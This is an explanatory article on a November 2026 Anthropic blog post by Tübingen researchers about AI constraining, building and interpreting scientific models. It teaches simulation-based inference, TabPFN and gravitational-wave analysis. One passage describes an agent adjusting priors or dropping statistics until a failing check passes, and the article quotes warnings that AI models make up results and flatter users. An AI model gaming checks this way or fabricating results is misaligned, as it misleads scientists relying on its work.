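# "Teaching AI to Build Scientific Models": The Tübingen Researchers' Post on Anthropic's Blog, November 2026

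## The post, its authors and what a scientific model is

A scientific model is a set of equations or a computer program that represents how part of the world works. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include models of atmospheric circulation, markets and evolution. Scientists spend much of their time building, testing, comparing and revising models, and until recently they did all of that work themselves.

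On 6 November 2026, three machine-learning researchers from Tübingen, Germany, published *Teaching AI to build scientific models* on the science blog of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Macke, Gedon and Wahl (2026) divide the work into three tasks: constraining a scientific model with data, building one, and interpreting it. They hold grants from Anthropic's AI for Science program.

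The word "model" has two meanings here. An AI model is a trained neural network, such as Claude. Scientific models can be as short as one line of algebra, and people wrote them for centuries before computers existed.

### A falling ball

Suppose someone drops a table-tennis ball from a window ten metres above the street. Gravity speeds the ball up at a constant rate g, about 9.81 metres per second for every second of fall. The air pushes back with a force that grows with the square of the speed. Together the two give an equation for how the downward speed v changes with time t:

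dv/dt = g − (k/m)·v²

Here m is the ball's mass, and k is a drag constant that depends on the ball's size and surface and on the density of the air. The equation is a scientific model of the fall. Its parameters are g, k and m, and someone has to set them from data before the equation can give specific predictions. For a table-tennis ball, k/m is roughly 0.14 per metre.

A simulator is a program that takes parameter values and produces the data the scientific model predicts. Going from causes to data in this way is called forward prediction. A simulator for the ball needs only a few lines of code. It starts the ball at a speed of zero and moves time forward in steps of a thousandth of a second. At each step it calculates the new speed from the equation and lowers the ball by the distance covered, until the ball has fallen ten metres. The fall takes 1.77 seconds with k/m at 0.14, and 1.43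 seconds with k at zero, which means no air.

Scientists usually have the data, in this case a stopwatch reading, and want to know the drag. Working back from observed data to the causes or parameter values that produced them is called an inverse problem. The crudest way to solve one is to run the simulator with many values of k/m and keep those whose fall times match the reading. If the stopwatch shows 1.77 seconds and may be off by 0.05 either way, every value from about 0.12 to 0.16 fits, so the answer is a range. Timing the fall can't determine k and m separately, because a ball with twice the mass and twice the drag constant falls in exactly the same way. Finding each one requires another kind of measurement, such as weighing the ball.

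Trial and error works for one unknown number, but with ten parameters and ten candidate values for each, it would take ten billion runs. Many scientific simulators take minutes or hours per run. Much research on inverse problems is about getting an answer from far fewer runs.

So far we have assumed the form of the equation, but it could be wrong. For very small or slow objects in a thick fluid, drag grows with the speed itself rather than its square, which gives dv/dt = g − b·v. With b set to 0.82 per second, this second equation also gives a fall of 1.77 seconds from ten metres for the table-tennis ball, so the single stopwatch reading fits both equations equally well. From fifty metres, the squared law gives 6.6 seconds and the other gives 5.4. A drop from a taller building would therefore decide between them, but nobody would think to try it without first writing down both equations.

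Both of these are mechanistic models, meaning scientific models whose parts stand for causes in the system, in this case gravity and air resistance. A purely predictive model has no such parts. A neural network trained on thousands of recorded drops from different heights might predict fall times within the recorded range better than either equation, but it would have no term for gravity or air resistance. To predict a ten-metre drop on the Moon, a user of the first equation sets g to 1.62 and k to zero and gets 3.5 seconds. A user of the network would have to collect new data from drops on the Moon.

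Neuroscientists are debating this distinction. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), published by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter five days after the Tübingen post, reported that they disagree over whether large AI models that predict the brain's responses will help anyone understand how brains work. Another Transmitter piece, the essay *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, describes a theory as a short description that accounts for a much larger body of observations. One of its examples is the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reduces the electrical impulse of a nerve cell to four variables. A large neural network that predicts the same recordings does not provide such a short description. The essay's author writes that "we now need scientific models of our scientific models", citing researchers who had to fit a second neural network to one trained on brain recordings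 to look for features that a person could interpret.

The objection has limits, since a doctor who wants warning of a seizure may need only a good prediction, whatever produces it. Mechanism matters more when someone plans to intervene, for instance with a drug, because the intervention may take the system outside the range of the recorded data. The Tübingen researchers approach the question from a mechanistic perspective.

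### The argument of the post

Macke and colleagues lay out their argument in three steps: constraining, building and interpreting. Constraining comes first, under the heading "Splitting the bill". A restaurant bill illustrates an inverse problem because many combinations of dishes add up to the same total. According to Darth Sahara (2026), who summarised the post for the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ научился самостоятельно создавать научные модели*, AI has made its clearest progress on this step. With simulation-based inference, a neural network learns from many simulator runs which parameter values could have produced the data, and it returns a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. Building applies the same idea "one level up", to the equations themselves. An agent, which is an AI model that works in steps and writes and runs code, receives a description of the system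 and the experimental data. It proposes several sets of equations, simulates them, compares the results with the observations and revises the equations, preferring simpler ones where they fit well. Interpreting, under the heading "Lost in translation", is the hardest step to automate, because even an exact match with observations does not prove that the equations describe the real mechanism. Macke and colleagues would therefore keep a whole set of explanations that fit the data, put more trust in predictions on which all of them agree, and treat disagreement as a reason to run a new experiment. The last section, "Cells and scales", argues that a single correct description becomes harder to find as systems grow. The large system in Darth Sahara's summary is the fruit fly brain, whose wiring diagram has more than 100,000 neurons.

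The evidence behind the three steps is uneven. Constraining relies on methods that researchers already use. For building, several groups have published systems in the past two years in which large language models (AI models trained on text) design scientific models. Darth Sahara reports that the developers tested these systems mostly on problems scientists had already solved, and that there is too little evidence that they can explain something new. For interpreting, the authors mainly propose a way to proceed.

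Their historical example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model. In 1951 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had equations for the nerve impulse, but Cambridge University's computer was out of action, so Huxley spent more than three weeks solving them on a mechanical calculator. In Darth Sahara's retelling, AI could do comparable work today in a few hours. An ordinary laptop can do Huxley's arithmetic in well under a second without AI, so the few hours presumably refer to the larger job of finding equations and fitting them to recordings. Solving the equations stopped being the obstacle for this model long ago, but people still had to choose the equations and work back from the data, and the post is about those two tasks.

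### The authors and their funder

Jakob Macke is Professor for Machine Learning in Science at the University of Tübingen and a Principal Investigator and Hector Endowed Fellow at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, part of a European network for AI research. According to the university's *Machine Learning in Science* page, his group develops computational methods that help scientists interpret empirical data. Much of his work is on mechanistic models of nerve cells and brain circuits. When he joined the ELLIS Institute, its scientific director, Bernhard Schölkopf, called him "a key contributor to simulation-based inference".

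Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl work in Macke's group. According to *Members*, the group's staff page, Gedon joined as a postdoctoral researcher in September 2024, after a doctorate in machine learning at Uppsala University in Sweden. He works on model discovery, the search for a scientific model's form as well as its parameter values, with applications in medicine. Wahl studied physics at Heidelberg and began his doctorate in the group in June 2025. A student assistant joined in February 2026 to work under Gedon and Wahl on model discovery with large language models.

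The authors know the field well because they work in it, but this also means they are judging their own line of work. Macke's group has developed algorithms for simulation-based inference for years, and one of its former members worked on a widely available software toolbox for it. The post reports the most progress on the step to which the group has contributed most. Other laboratories can run the toolbox and check its results, so this is no reason to disbelieve the report. Research on agents that propose equations is newer and has fewer checks.

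Anthropic also has an interest. In May 2025 it started AI for Science, which gives researchers free credits for using Claude, and for more than a year most of the credits went to biologists. In August 2026, *Expanding our support for scientists* (Anthropic, 2026) opened the credits to projects in other fields, including ones that need a lot of computing. It also offered scientists 10,000 subscription seats for one year, with standard seats free and seats with higher usage limits at 15 dollars a month. On 28 October, nine days before the Tübingen post, *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (Anthropic, 2026) named 20 scientific foundations, institutions and research groups as partners. By then the company had supported hundreds of projects, in fields from medicine to climate science and mathematics.

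Macke, Gedon and Wahl are thus writing on the website of their funder, Anthropic, which sells the AI models whose usefulness to science they discuss. Free credits also get researchers used to working with one company's product. This doesn't make the post wrong, but where it is optimistic about AI, readers should look for tests by people without a stake in the result.

The post cautions that agents had yet to prove themselves on new phenomena. Such reservations deserve only a little extra credit as statements against interest, because caution is normal on the blog, which takes articles from guests as well as from Anthropic's own researchers. When Anthropic introduced the blog, it described AI's scientific abilities as "in many ways, still in beta" and warned that AI models can make up results, flatter their users and get stuck on problems that a specialist would find trivial.

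### Press coverage

iXBT published Darth Sahara's article on 9 November, three days after the post. Its headline, in translation, announces that "AI has learned to create scientific models on its own" and adds that Anthropic has shown how this works. Both halves overstate the case. Anthropic's own one-line description of the post has AI "starting to change how scientific models are built and interpreted", which is a good deal weaker than having learned to do it alone. And the people doing the showing were the Tübingen researchers, as the article's first sentence makes clear; Anthropic published and funded them. Further down, Darth Sahara also supplies the fact that most undercuts "on its own", namely that the tests so far have mostly been on problems with known answers.

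Dellinger's (2026) Gizmodo article from the same day, *Anthropic’s Says Its New AI Model Can Solve Black Hole Mysteries*, was about the release of two AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, not this post.

The iXBT article also changes the order of the steps, putting building before the fitting of parameters, as a scientist starting from nothing would. The post covers constraining first because, as its headings show, building applies the same method to equations instead of parameters, and a reader needs the simpler case first.

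The line under the headline is more careful. It says roughly that agreement between calculations and observations is not yet enough for a real scientific discovery. This is close to the post's argument about interpretation, but the word "yet" suggests that a closer match might one day be enough. In the ball example, a perfect stopwatch would not have helped, because both drag laws give 1.77 seconds from ten metres. Telling them apart requires a drop from a different height.

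## Constraining a model: which parameter values fit the data

The table-tennis ball example had one unknown number, and the answer was a range. In a model with two or more parameters, a change in one can also compensate for a change in another. To explain this step, Macke and colleagues use the example of a restaurant bill, which shows the effect with only two parameters.

### A bill of 60 euros

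The numbers in this example are an illustration and do not come from the post. Anna and Ben had dinner together, and a colleague wants to know how much each of them spent. The colleague has only a smudged receipt, on which the total looks like 60 euros, with a reading error of about 2 euros. The scientific model has one line:

total = a + b + error

The parameters a and b are Anna's and Ben's shares. From earlier dinners, the colleague expects each share to be about 25 euros with a standard deviation of 10, so each has about a two in three chance of being between 15 and 35. Knowing one share would not change the colleague's guess about the other. The colleague's probabilities before seeing the receipt are the prior, and those after taking it into account are the posterior.

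If all the uncertainties follow bell curves, finding the posterior takes a few lines of arithmetic. The colleague expected a total of 50 euros, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 10² + 10² + 2² = 204. The receipt is 10 euros higher than expected. Anna's share accounts for 100 of the 204 in variance, so the estimate of her share rises by 10 × 100/204 = 4.9 euros, to 29.9. Its variance falls from 100 to 100 − 100²/204 = 51, a standard deviation of 7.1. Ben's share has the same estimate and standard deviation.

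The two shares now have a correlation of about −0.96, where −1 would mean that every extra euro for Anna is a euro less for Ben. Their sum is 59.8, with a standard deviation of only 2. The standard deviation of their difference is still 14.1, as it was before dinner, because the receipt contains no information about the difference. Removing the reading error entirely would only reduce the standard deviation of each share from 7.14 to 7.07.

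Parameters are identifiable if the data could, in principle, single out one set of values for them. A total identifies a + b but not a and b separately. Similarly, the ball's fall time depends only on the ratio k/m, so it cannot identify k and m separately. A different kind of data helps. Suppose the waiter remembers that Anna spent 35 euros, give or take 3. The estimates then become 34.2 euros for Anna, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and 25.7 for Ben, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The waiter's memory of Anna's share also constrains Ben's because the total links the two.

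Reporting only the best estimate, 29.9 euros each, would hide all of this. The even split comes entirely from the prior, which treated Anna and Ben alike. Shares of 20 and 40 euros also add up to 60, but they predict a different amount for Anna if she comes alone. Darth Sahara wants a whole distribution of parameter values because settings that reproduce the data equally well can still lead to different predictions.

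### Bayes' rule and the likelihood

The arithmetic above is a special case of Bayes' rule:

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) · p(θ) / p(x)

Here θ stands for the parameters and x for the data. The prior is p(θ) and the posterior is p(θ | x). The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability of getting these data if the parameters have the values θ. Dividing by p(x), the overall probability of the data, makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

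For the receipt, the likelihood is a short formula, proportional to exp(−(60 − a − b)²/8). It is highest when the shares add up to 60, and falls to about 14 percent of that maximum when they add up to 56. Many simulators have no such formula. A simulator of a nerve cell, for example, may include channels in the cell's membrane that open and close at random, so two runs with the same parameters give different recordings. To calculate the probability of one recording, a scientist would have to add up the probabilities of every hidden sequence of openings and closings that could have produced it.

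*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide that Macke co-wrote, illustrates the problem with a simulator of a thrown ball. The parameter is the angle of the throw, and the data are the distance the ball travels. Because of a random tailwind, the same angle doesn't always give the same distance. The sum over hidden events is still manageable here because the wind is the only one, but real simulators may have thousands. Others are black-box programs, which a scientist can run without being able to write down the probabilities inside them. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard way of exploring a posterior, moves through parameter values step by step and needs the likelihood at every step, so it can't work directly with such programs.

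Scientists can still run the simulator, and each run is a random draw from the likelihood. Simulation-based inference estimates the posterior from these runs alone. An older version, Approximate Bayesian Computation, uses the same trial and error as the falling ball example. It draws candidate values from the prior and keeps those whose simulated data match the real data within a set tolerance.

In the dinner example, a tolerance of 1 euro would keep about 4 percent of the runs, which is workable. If the data consisted of seven independent numbers, each as hard to match as the total, only about one run in three billion would be kept. A looser tolerance keeps more runs but makes the posterior less accurate. With data such as a voltage recording, someone also has to decide what counts as close.

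### Neural posterior estimation

Neural posterior estimation makes use of every run, including those that come nowhere near the real data. George Papamakarios and Iain Murray published an early version in 2016, and Macke's group applied and extended the approach from 2017 on. It has four steps:

1. Draw many sets of parameter values from the prior.
2. Run the simulator once with each set. This gives pairs of parameters and simulated data, (θ₁, x₁), (θ₂, x₂) and so on.
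3. Train a neural network, written q(θ | x), on the pairs. Its input is data and its output is a probability distribution over the parameters. Training adjusts the network to make the sum of −log q(θᵢ | xᵢ) over all the pairs as small as possible.
4. Give the trained network the real data. Its output is an estimate of the posterior.

The quantity −log q(θᵢ | xᵢ) is small when the network gives a high probability to the parameters that produced the simulated data. On average, it also penalises a curve that is too narrow or too wide. For example, if the network correctly puts Anna's average share at 29.9 across all simulated dinners with a total of 60, the average of −log q is 3.4 when the network also outputs the correct standard deviation of 7.1. The average rises to 8.0 with a standard deviation of 2, because Anna's true share often lies far outside such a narrow curve, and to 4.0 with a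 standard deviation of 20, because the curve spreads its probability too thinly.

In general, the average exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. Lowering the average therefore moves q towards the true posterior, even though the procedure never computes the likelihood. How close q gets depends on the number of simulations and on whether the network is flexible enough to represent the posterior.

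For the dinner, a well-trained network would learn that Anna's expected share is 25 + 0.49 × (total − 50), with a standard deviation of 7.1. This rule covers every possible receipt, so the next one needs no new simulations. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the user runs the simulations once and all later uses benefit from them. According to Darth Sahara, the Hodgkin–Huxley model may need about 100,000 simulations and more complex systems need millions, after which the network can estimate the parameters for a new experiment in seconds.

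Deistler and colleagues carry out the four steps for the thrown ball with 1,000 simulations, then give the network distances of 13, 15 and 16 metres. For 13 metres, the posterior has two separate peaks because a low throw and a high throw both land there, while one in between goes further. A network that could output only a mean and a standard deviation would put its best guess between the peaks, at an angle that sends the ball too far. Deistler and colleagues instead use a normalizing flow, a type of network that bends a simple bell curve into a complicated shape through a series of reversible steps.

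Researchers now often use diffusion models for the same job. These neural networks start from random noise and remove it little by little until a draw from the posterior remains. They are more flexible when there are many parameters, but according to Deistler and colleagues they usually take more computation per draw. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference*, by Arruda, Bracher and colleagues, reviews the many design choices involved.

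In neural likelihood estimation, the network learns the missing likelihood instead of the posterior, and a standard method such as Markov chain Monte Carlo then uses it to find the posterior. This takes longer for each new dataset but suits experiments with many repeated trials. Because the probabilities of independent trials multiply, a network trained on single trials can handle a hundred of them, whereas training a network for neural posterior estimation would typically require a hundred simulated trials for every set of parameters. In neural ratio estimation, another alternative, a classifier learns to tell matching pairs of parameters and data from randomly shuffled ones.

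### Choices that people make beforehand

The first step is to choose a prior. Many scientists treat every value in a plausible range as equally probable. Deistler and colleagues point out that this is less neutral than it looks, because it depends on the scale. If a parameter lies between 1 and 100, an even spread gives values below 10 a probability of 9 percent, while an even spread on a logarithmic scale gives them 50 percent. A prior that is too wide also wastes simulations on values that produce nothing like the real data, and one that is too narrow can exclude the true value.

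Neuroscientists also have to decide which features of the data to use. A voltage recording can contain many thousands of numbers, so they often reduce it to a few summary statistics, such as the number of impulses and the average voltage, or let a second network learn a summary during training. Any summary may discard information that distinguishes two sets of parameter values. The parameters are then not identifiable from the summary, even if they were identifiable from the full recording.

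### Checking the answer

A trained network returns a distribution for any input, even when that distribution is wrong. Deistler and colleagues therefore recommend validating the results before drawing any scientific conclusions.

Before training, the scientist can run the check that takes the least work, the prior predictive check. They simulate data with parameters from the prior and see whether the real data fall within the range of the results. After training, they can run a posterior predictive check, which does the same with parameters from the posterior. If the simulated recordings look nothing like the real one, something is wrong with the network, the prior or the simulator. But a network that put Anna's and Ben's shares at exactly 30 each would pass, because the shares add up to 60, even though it had wrongly ruled out 20 and 40, which also add up to 60.

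Simulation-based calibration can catch this kind of overconfidence. The scientist draws shares from the prior, simulates a receipt from them, gives it to the network and records where the true share falls in the network's posterior. Over 1,000 repetitions, the true share should fall inside the network's 90 percent range about 900 times. If it falls inside only 700 times, the ranges are too narrow. In the full version, the scientist ranks the true value among random draws from the posterior. All ranks should occur equally often, and too many very high and very low ranks are a sign of overconfidence.

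Calibration can also miss a bad network. One that ignored the receipt and always returned the prior would score a perfect 900, because 90 percent of draws from the prior fall in the prior's 90 percent range. A posterior predictive check would expose it, because its simulated totals would scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 14. The two checks are therefore useful together.

No test on simulated data, including calibration, can show that the simulator resembles the real system. A scientific model is misspecified when no parameter setting makes it match the process that produced the data. In one of Deistler and colleagues' examples, a strong gust carries the ball further than any throw in the simulations, which include only weak wind. In another, someone throws the ball backwards, at an angle outside the prior.

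Deistler and colleagues warn that the network may return a narrow posterior in the wrong place, and that it often gives neither the nearest possible answer nor a very wide posterior. The network never received an input like this one during training, so nothing corrected its output for such inputs. The prior predictive check catches both of these examples because the real distance lies outside everything the simulator produced.

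Other errors pass every check. Suppose the 60-euro receipt includes a 10-euro service charge that the colleague doesn't know about. Shares adding up to 60 reproduce the receipt perfectly, the prior allows them, and the calibration is flawless. But the colleague concludes that Anna and Ben ordered food for 59.8 euros, with a standard deviation of 2, when the true figure is 50, almost five standard deviations away. A more precise reading of the receipt would make the colleague more certain of the wrong number. Strictly speaking, this isn't misspecification, because the scientific model can match the data. The parameter values compensate for a cause missing from the model, and only new data, such as an itemised bill, would reveal the error.

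Scientists who know that their simulator captures only some features of the data have traditionally chosen summary statistics that leave out the rest. Newer methods try to make the inference itself robust to the simulator's flaws. *Misspecification-Aware Simulation-Based Inference*, or *MA-SBI* (2026), proposes guiding the inference with a "side channel", a source of information besides the main data.

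### From 18 million simulations to 50,000

Macke's group has tested these methods on nerve cells for years. In 2020, Pedro Gonçalves, Macke and colleagues applied neural posterior estimation to the Hodgkin–Huxley model and to the pyloric network, a small circuit of nerve cells in the crab that produces a steady rhythm. The circuit's simulator has three nerve cells with eight conductances each, each measuring how easily ions pass through one kind of channel. It also has seven connections between the cells, for a total of 31 parameters.

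The method worked on the crab circuit, but it needed 18 million simulations. About 99 percent of the parameter settings drawn from the prior produced voltages so implausible that the scientists could not calculate the summary statistics. If that rate held for the whole set, only about 180,000 of the runs were usable. Later work reduced the number of simulations by training a classifier to recognise such settings in advance, and by running the simulations in rounds, each concentrated on the parameter values that still looked probable. The most recent of these methods needed 150,000 simulations.

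*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues, 2025) went further by leaving out the training step. Gedon and Macke supervised the work. The method uses TabPFN, a neural network that other researchers had trained on large numbers of artificial tables, each generated by random rules of cause and effect. Given a table of examples and one incomplete row, TabPFN returns a probability distribution for the missing entry. Here the examples are simulations, the incomplete row contains the real data, and the missing entry is a parameter.

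TabPFN can fill in only one number at a time, so the method works through the parameters in order. For the dinner, it would first draw Anna's share, say 35, from a distribution based on the total, with a mean of 29.9 and a standard deviation of 7.1. It would then add the 35 to the row and draw Ben's share from a distribution based on both the total and Anna's share, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 2. Repeating the two draws many times reproduces the trade-off between the shares. A simulator with 31 parameters needs 31 such steps for each complete set of values, which makes the method slower than an ordinary trained network.

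Vetter and colleagues first tried the method on a set of standard test problems with correct posteriors available for comparison. They trained a classifier to distinguish draws from the estimated posterior from draws from the correct one. An accuracy of 0.5 means the classifier can only guess, so the two posteriors match, and 1.0 means they are completely different. With 100 simulations, the new method was clearly better than neural posterior estimation and neural likelihood estimation on most problems. With 1,000 or 10,000, it was generally competitive, though some of the older methods beat it on particular problems. TabPFN handles only about 10,000 rows well, so for larger sets the researchers kept only the simulations closest to the real data. With this filter, the method matched or beat the other methods at 100,000 simulations.

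They also tested misspecification, using 100 simulations from a simple scientific model that they deliberately made wrong. Both the new method and ordinary neural posterior estimation got worse as the error grew, and a wrong prior did more damage than a wrong account of how the data arise. The new method performed better over a wider range of errors, but it is still vulnerable to misspecification. The test used two parameters and bell curves, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform with a badly wrong simulator of a brain circuit.

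The tests on nerve cells are closer to real science. Vetter and colleagues used a version of the Hodgkin–Huxley model with eight parameters and reduced each recording to seven summary statistics. They ran their method in rounds on ten real recordings from the Allen cell type database, a public collection. With 10,000 simulations per recording, the simulated voltages closely resembled the real ones. The older method that also works in rounds needed about ten times as many simulations to reach the same quality.

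Nobody knows the true parameter values of the ten real cells. The authors therefore made an artificial recording for each cell, using parameter values they had chosen, and the posteriors for these recordings were tightly concentrated around the correct values. This shows that the inference works when the simulator is correct. For the real cells, the only evidence is that the voltages match. In the calibration check, the version without rounds did well with 1,000 and 100,000 simulations but was slightly overconfident with 10,000.

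For the crab circuit, they ran 5,000 simulations and then 1,000 more in each of 45 rounds, for a total of 50,000. By then, about 99 percent of the parameter settings drawn from the posterior gave plausible voltages, compared with about 1 percent of those drawn from the prior. The simulator produced a rhythm that closely resembled the measured one when its parameters were set to the posterior average.

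The drop from 18 million to 50,000 simulations is impressive, but the two numbers are only partly comparable. The 18 million simulations trained a network that can handle any later recording, whereas simulations run in rounds target one recording and are much less useful for the next. A fairer comparison is with the 150,000 simulations of the best earlier method of the same kind, which is a threefold improvement. Ten nerve cells at 10,000 simulations each add up to 100,000, the same number that Darth Sahara gives for a reusable Hodgkin–Huxley network. A laboratory with one recording and a slow simulator therefore gains a lot from the new method, but one with thousands of recordings may be better off with a network that it trains once.

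Vetter and colleagues expect trained networks to keep an advantage where simulations are plentiful and sampling has to be fast, as in some areas of astrophysics, where physicists use neural posterior estimation to analyze gravitational waves. Trained networks also did better when the data were too large for TabPFN and needed a learned summary. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) addresses this limitation by using pretrained tabular networks to produce the summary.

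Macke's group also helped create the test problems, which may favour the kind of problem the group knows best. However, the crab circuit was a standard difficult case long before TabPFN existed. The reduction in simulations is among the best-supported claims in this area.

### What agents add

The networks described so far are all special-purpose programs that turn data into probabilities. A language model would be a poor replacement for them, but agents can contribute to the work surrounding the inference.

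To constrain a model, someone has to turn the equations into a fast simulator, look up plausible ranges for the parameters, run 100,000 simulations on a computing cluster, pick a network, train it and carry out the checks. Much of this work suits automation. The simulations don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel. Standard software makes it easy to switch networks, and scientists can reuse the same simulations when they do.

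Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, a product page for the company's research software, advertises an agent that writes the scripts for such jobs, submits them to a cluster and manages them there. It also keeps data and results in memory between steps of an analysis. These are a vendor's claims about convenience and are not evidence that the resulting posteriors are correct. Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, in the magazine The Scientist, reports that researchers praised many of the software's features but thought its reasoning needed work.

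Weak reasoning would do the most harm in the choices that no program checks. An agent can find a published range for a conductance within minutes, but the range may come from another species or another temperature. It can also run a posterior predictive check, see it fail, and widen the prior or drop a summary statistic until the check passes. People do this too, often with good reason. But after twenty such changes, a match with the recording is weak evidence for the model, because the agent chose the setup to produce that match. For a fairer test, a scientist can withhold some recordings from the agent until it has finished.

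## Black holes: fitting a known theory and calculating within one

Darth Sahara's summary of the Tübingen post contains no black hole example. Still, research on black holes helps to separate two easily confused jobs, fitting a known theory to data and calculating within one. To estimate the masses and spins of real black holes, physicists assume that Einstein's general relativity is correct and work back from data. Macke has co-written several papers on doing this with neural networks. Claude's recent results on black holes are calculations within theories that physicists had already written down, and involve no data.

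### Reading a gravitational wave

Two black holes orbiting each other send out gravitational waves, ripples in space that carry energy away, so the orbit shrinks and they circle faster until they merge. The LIGO detectors in the United States use laser light to compare the lengths of two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A typical strong wave changes those lengths by about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

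Here the simulator takes the properties of the two black holes and produces the wave that general relativity predicts. For most of the signal, the frequency f rises at a rate of roughly

df/dt = (96/5) · π^(8/3) · (GM/c³)^(5/3) · f^(11/3)

where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. M is the chirp mass, a combination of the two masses m₁ and m₂:

M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

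Physicists can measure the signal's frequency and how fast it rises, so the chirp mass is usually the quantity they know best. For two black holes of 30 solar masses each, the chirp mass is 26.1 solar masses, and the frequency is rising by about 225 hertz per second when it passes 50 hertz. But a pair of 40 and 23 solar masses has almost the same chirp mass, 26.2, so the chirp mass alone isn't enough to work out the two masses. The last few orbits help to tell the pairs apart, because they depend on the masses in other ways.

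The spins affect the wave more weakly. Spins in the same direction as the orbit delay the merger, while tilted spins make the orbit wobble, so the wave's strength rises and falls. The data usually constrain an average of the two spins much better than either spin alone.

Physicists estimate the distance from the strength of the wave, but the strength also depends on the viewing angle. A pair of black holes sends out waves about twice as strong along the axis of the orbit as in its plane, so a pair seen from above can look like a pair half as far away seen from the side. An error in the distance also affects the estimated masses. The expansion of the universe stretches waves on their way here, which makes distant black holes look heavier than they are, and physicists need the distance to correct for this.

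There are 15 parameters: two masses, six numbers for the spins, the distance, two coordinates on the sky, three angles for the orbit and the wave, and the time of the merger.

### From a day to 20 seconds

In 2021, standard codes needed about a day per event to explore these 15 parameters. That year, Maximilian Dax, Macke and colleagues used neural posterior estimation, which trains a network on simulated signals, to analyse eight real mergers. Their network, DINGO, took about 20 seconds per event, and its results agreed very closely with those of the standard codes. Detector noise changes from one event to the next, so they gave the network an estimate of the current noise along with the signal to avoid retraining it for every event.

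Scientists use this method for nerve cells because they can't write down the likelihood, but gravitational-wave physicists usually can. They treat the noise as random, with a known strength at each frequency. They then subtract a predicted wave from the data and calculate how probable the remainder is. The network's advantage was speed, and researchers could use the known likelihood to check its answers.

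Dax, Macke and colleagues added this check in 2023, using a technique called importance sampling. They draw parameter values θ from the network's posterior q and give each draw a weight:

w = p(x | θ) · p(θ) / q(θ | x)

The numerator is the likelihood times the prior, from Bayes' rule. A draw gets a large weight if the network gave it too little probability and a small weight if the network gave it too much. With enough draws, the weighted set follows the correct posterior even if the network was somewhat inaccurate.

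The weights also show how far off the network was. For n draws with weights w, the sample efficiency is (Σw)² / (n·Σw²). If four draws have equal weights, the efficiency is 100 percent. If one of them has all the weight, it is 25 percent, because only one draw in four is useful. Across 42 mergers, the median efficiency was about 10 percent. At that efficiency, 100,000 draws are as useful as about 10,000 from a perfect network. Generating more draws takes little compute, and when the efficiency for an event is very low, physicists know to use a slower code for it.

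Importance sampling can't correct for a region of plausible values that the network never draws from, because there are no samples there to weight, and the efficiency can still look good. It also corrects the posterior only under the assumed waves and noise. If general relativity were slightly wrong, the result would be a very accurate posterior for the wrong model.

Collisions between neutron stars, the dense remnants of collapsed stars, need even faster analysis because they can give off light that fades within days, and astronomers need to know where to point their telescopes. After the first such detection, in 2017, astronomers took almost eleven hours to find the light. The signals are also much longer. Two neutron stars of 1.4 solar masses each take more than two and a half minutes to go from 20 hertz to the merger, compared with about one second for two black holes of 30 solar masses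 each.

In 2025, Dax, Macke and colleagues published a version of DINGO for neutron stars that completes a full analysis in one second. The network works with a compressed signal. A rough value for the chirp mass is enough to predict most of the rise in frequency, and removing that rise leaves a slowly changing remainder that takes far fewer numbers to describe. Its sky positions were about 30 percent more precise than those from the approximate methods observatories used for fast alerts.

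The same approach is now spreading to other data on neutron stars. *Simulation-based inference for neutron star pulse profile modeling* (Guillot 2026) applies it to simulated data for NICER, an X-ray telescope on the International Space Station. Some neutron stars have hot spots that move in and out of view as the star turns, which makes the X-rays pulse. Gravity bends the X-rays around the star, so the shape of the pulse depends on the star's mass and radius. Knowing both helps narrow down how matter behaves at densities that no laboratory can reach.

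The method in this work runs its simulations in rounds, an approach Macke's group published in 2022. Guillot tested it on two simple scientific models of a star, one with a single round hot spot and one with two. The method recovered the true values in both cases. Its results agreed with those of the standard code, and it ran 33 to 242 times faster. At 242 times faster, a ten-day analysis would take about an hour.

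The comparison also covered the evidence, the p(x) in Bayes' rule. The evidence measures how well a whole scientific model predicts the data, averaged over its prior, so it can help a scientist choose between a model with one spot and a model with two. The new method and the standard code differed by 0.2 to 0.4 in the natural logarithm of the evidence, or a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 in the evidence itself. That difference is harmless if the evidence is 100 times higher for two spots than for one, but it could matter if the two values are close. Real stars are a harder test, because their spots need not be round or have the same temperature throughout.

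### Testing relativity on a loud signal

All of these analyses assume that general relativity is correct. A good fit gives some support to the theory, but slightly wrong estimates of the masses or spins could compensate for a small departure from it. To test the theory, physicists look for two ways of measuring the same quantity that would give different results if the theory were wrong.

On 14 January 2025, LIGO detected GW250114, the loudest gravitational wave yet recorded at the time. Relative to the noise, its signal was about three times as strong as that of the first detection, in 2015. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, which run detectors in the United States, Italy and Japan, estimated that two black holes of about 34 and 32 solar masses had merged into one of about 63. The gravitational waves carried away the remaining mass as energy.

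One of their tests concerned a theorem that Stephen Hawking proved in 1971. It states that the total surface area of black holes cannot decrease. A black hole with mass M and spin χ, which runs from 0 to 1, has the area

A = 8π(GM/c²)² · (1 + √(1 − χ²))

If the spins of the original black holes are set to zero, this gives a combined area of about 240,000 square kilometres. The merged black hole, with a spin of 0.68, has an area of about 370,000 square kilometres.

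These figures alone don't test the theorem, because they come from fitting the whole signal with waves calculated from general relativity, in which the area always grows. The physicists therefore analysed the early and late parts of the signal separately, leaving out up to five of the strongest cycles around the merger. The early part gave the areas of the two original black holes, and the late part gave the area of the merged one. The final area could have come out smaller than the original two combined, but with high probability it was larger.

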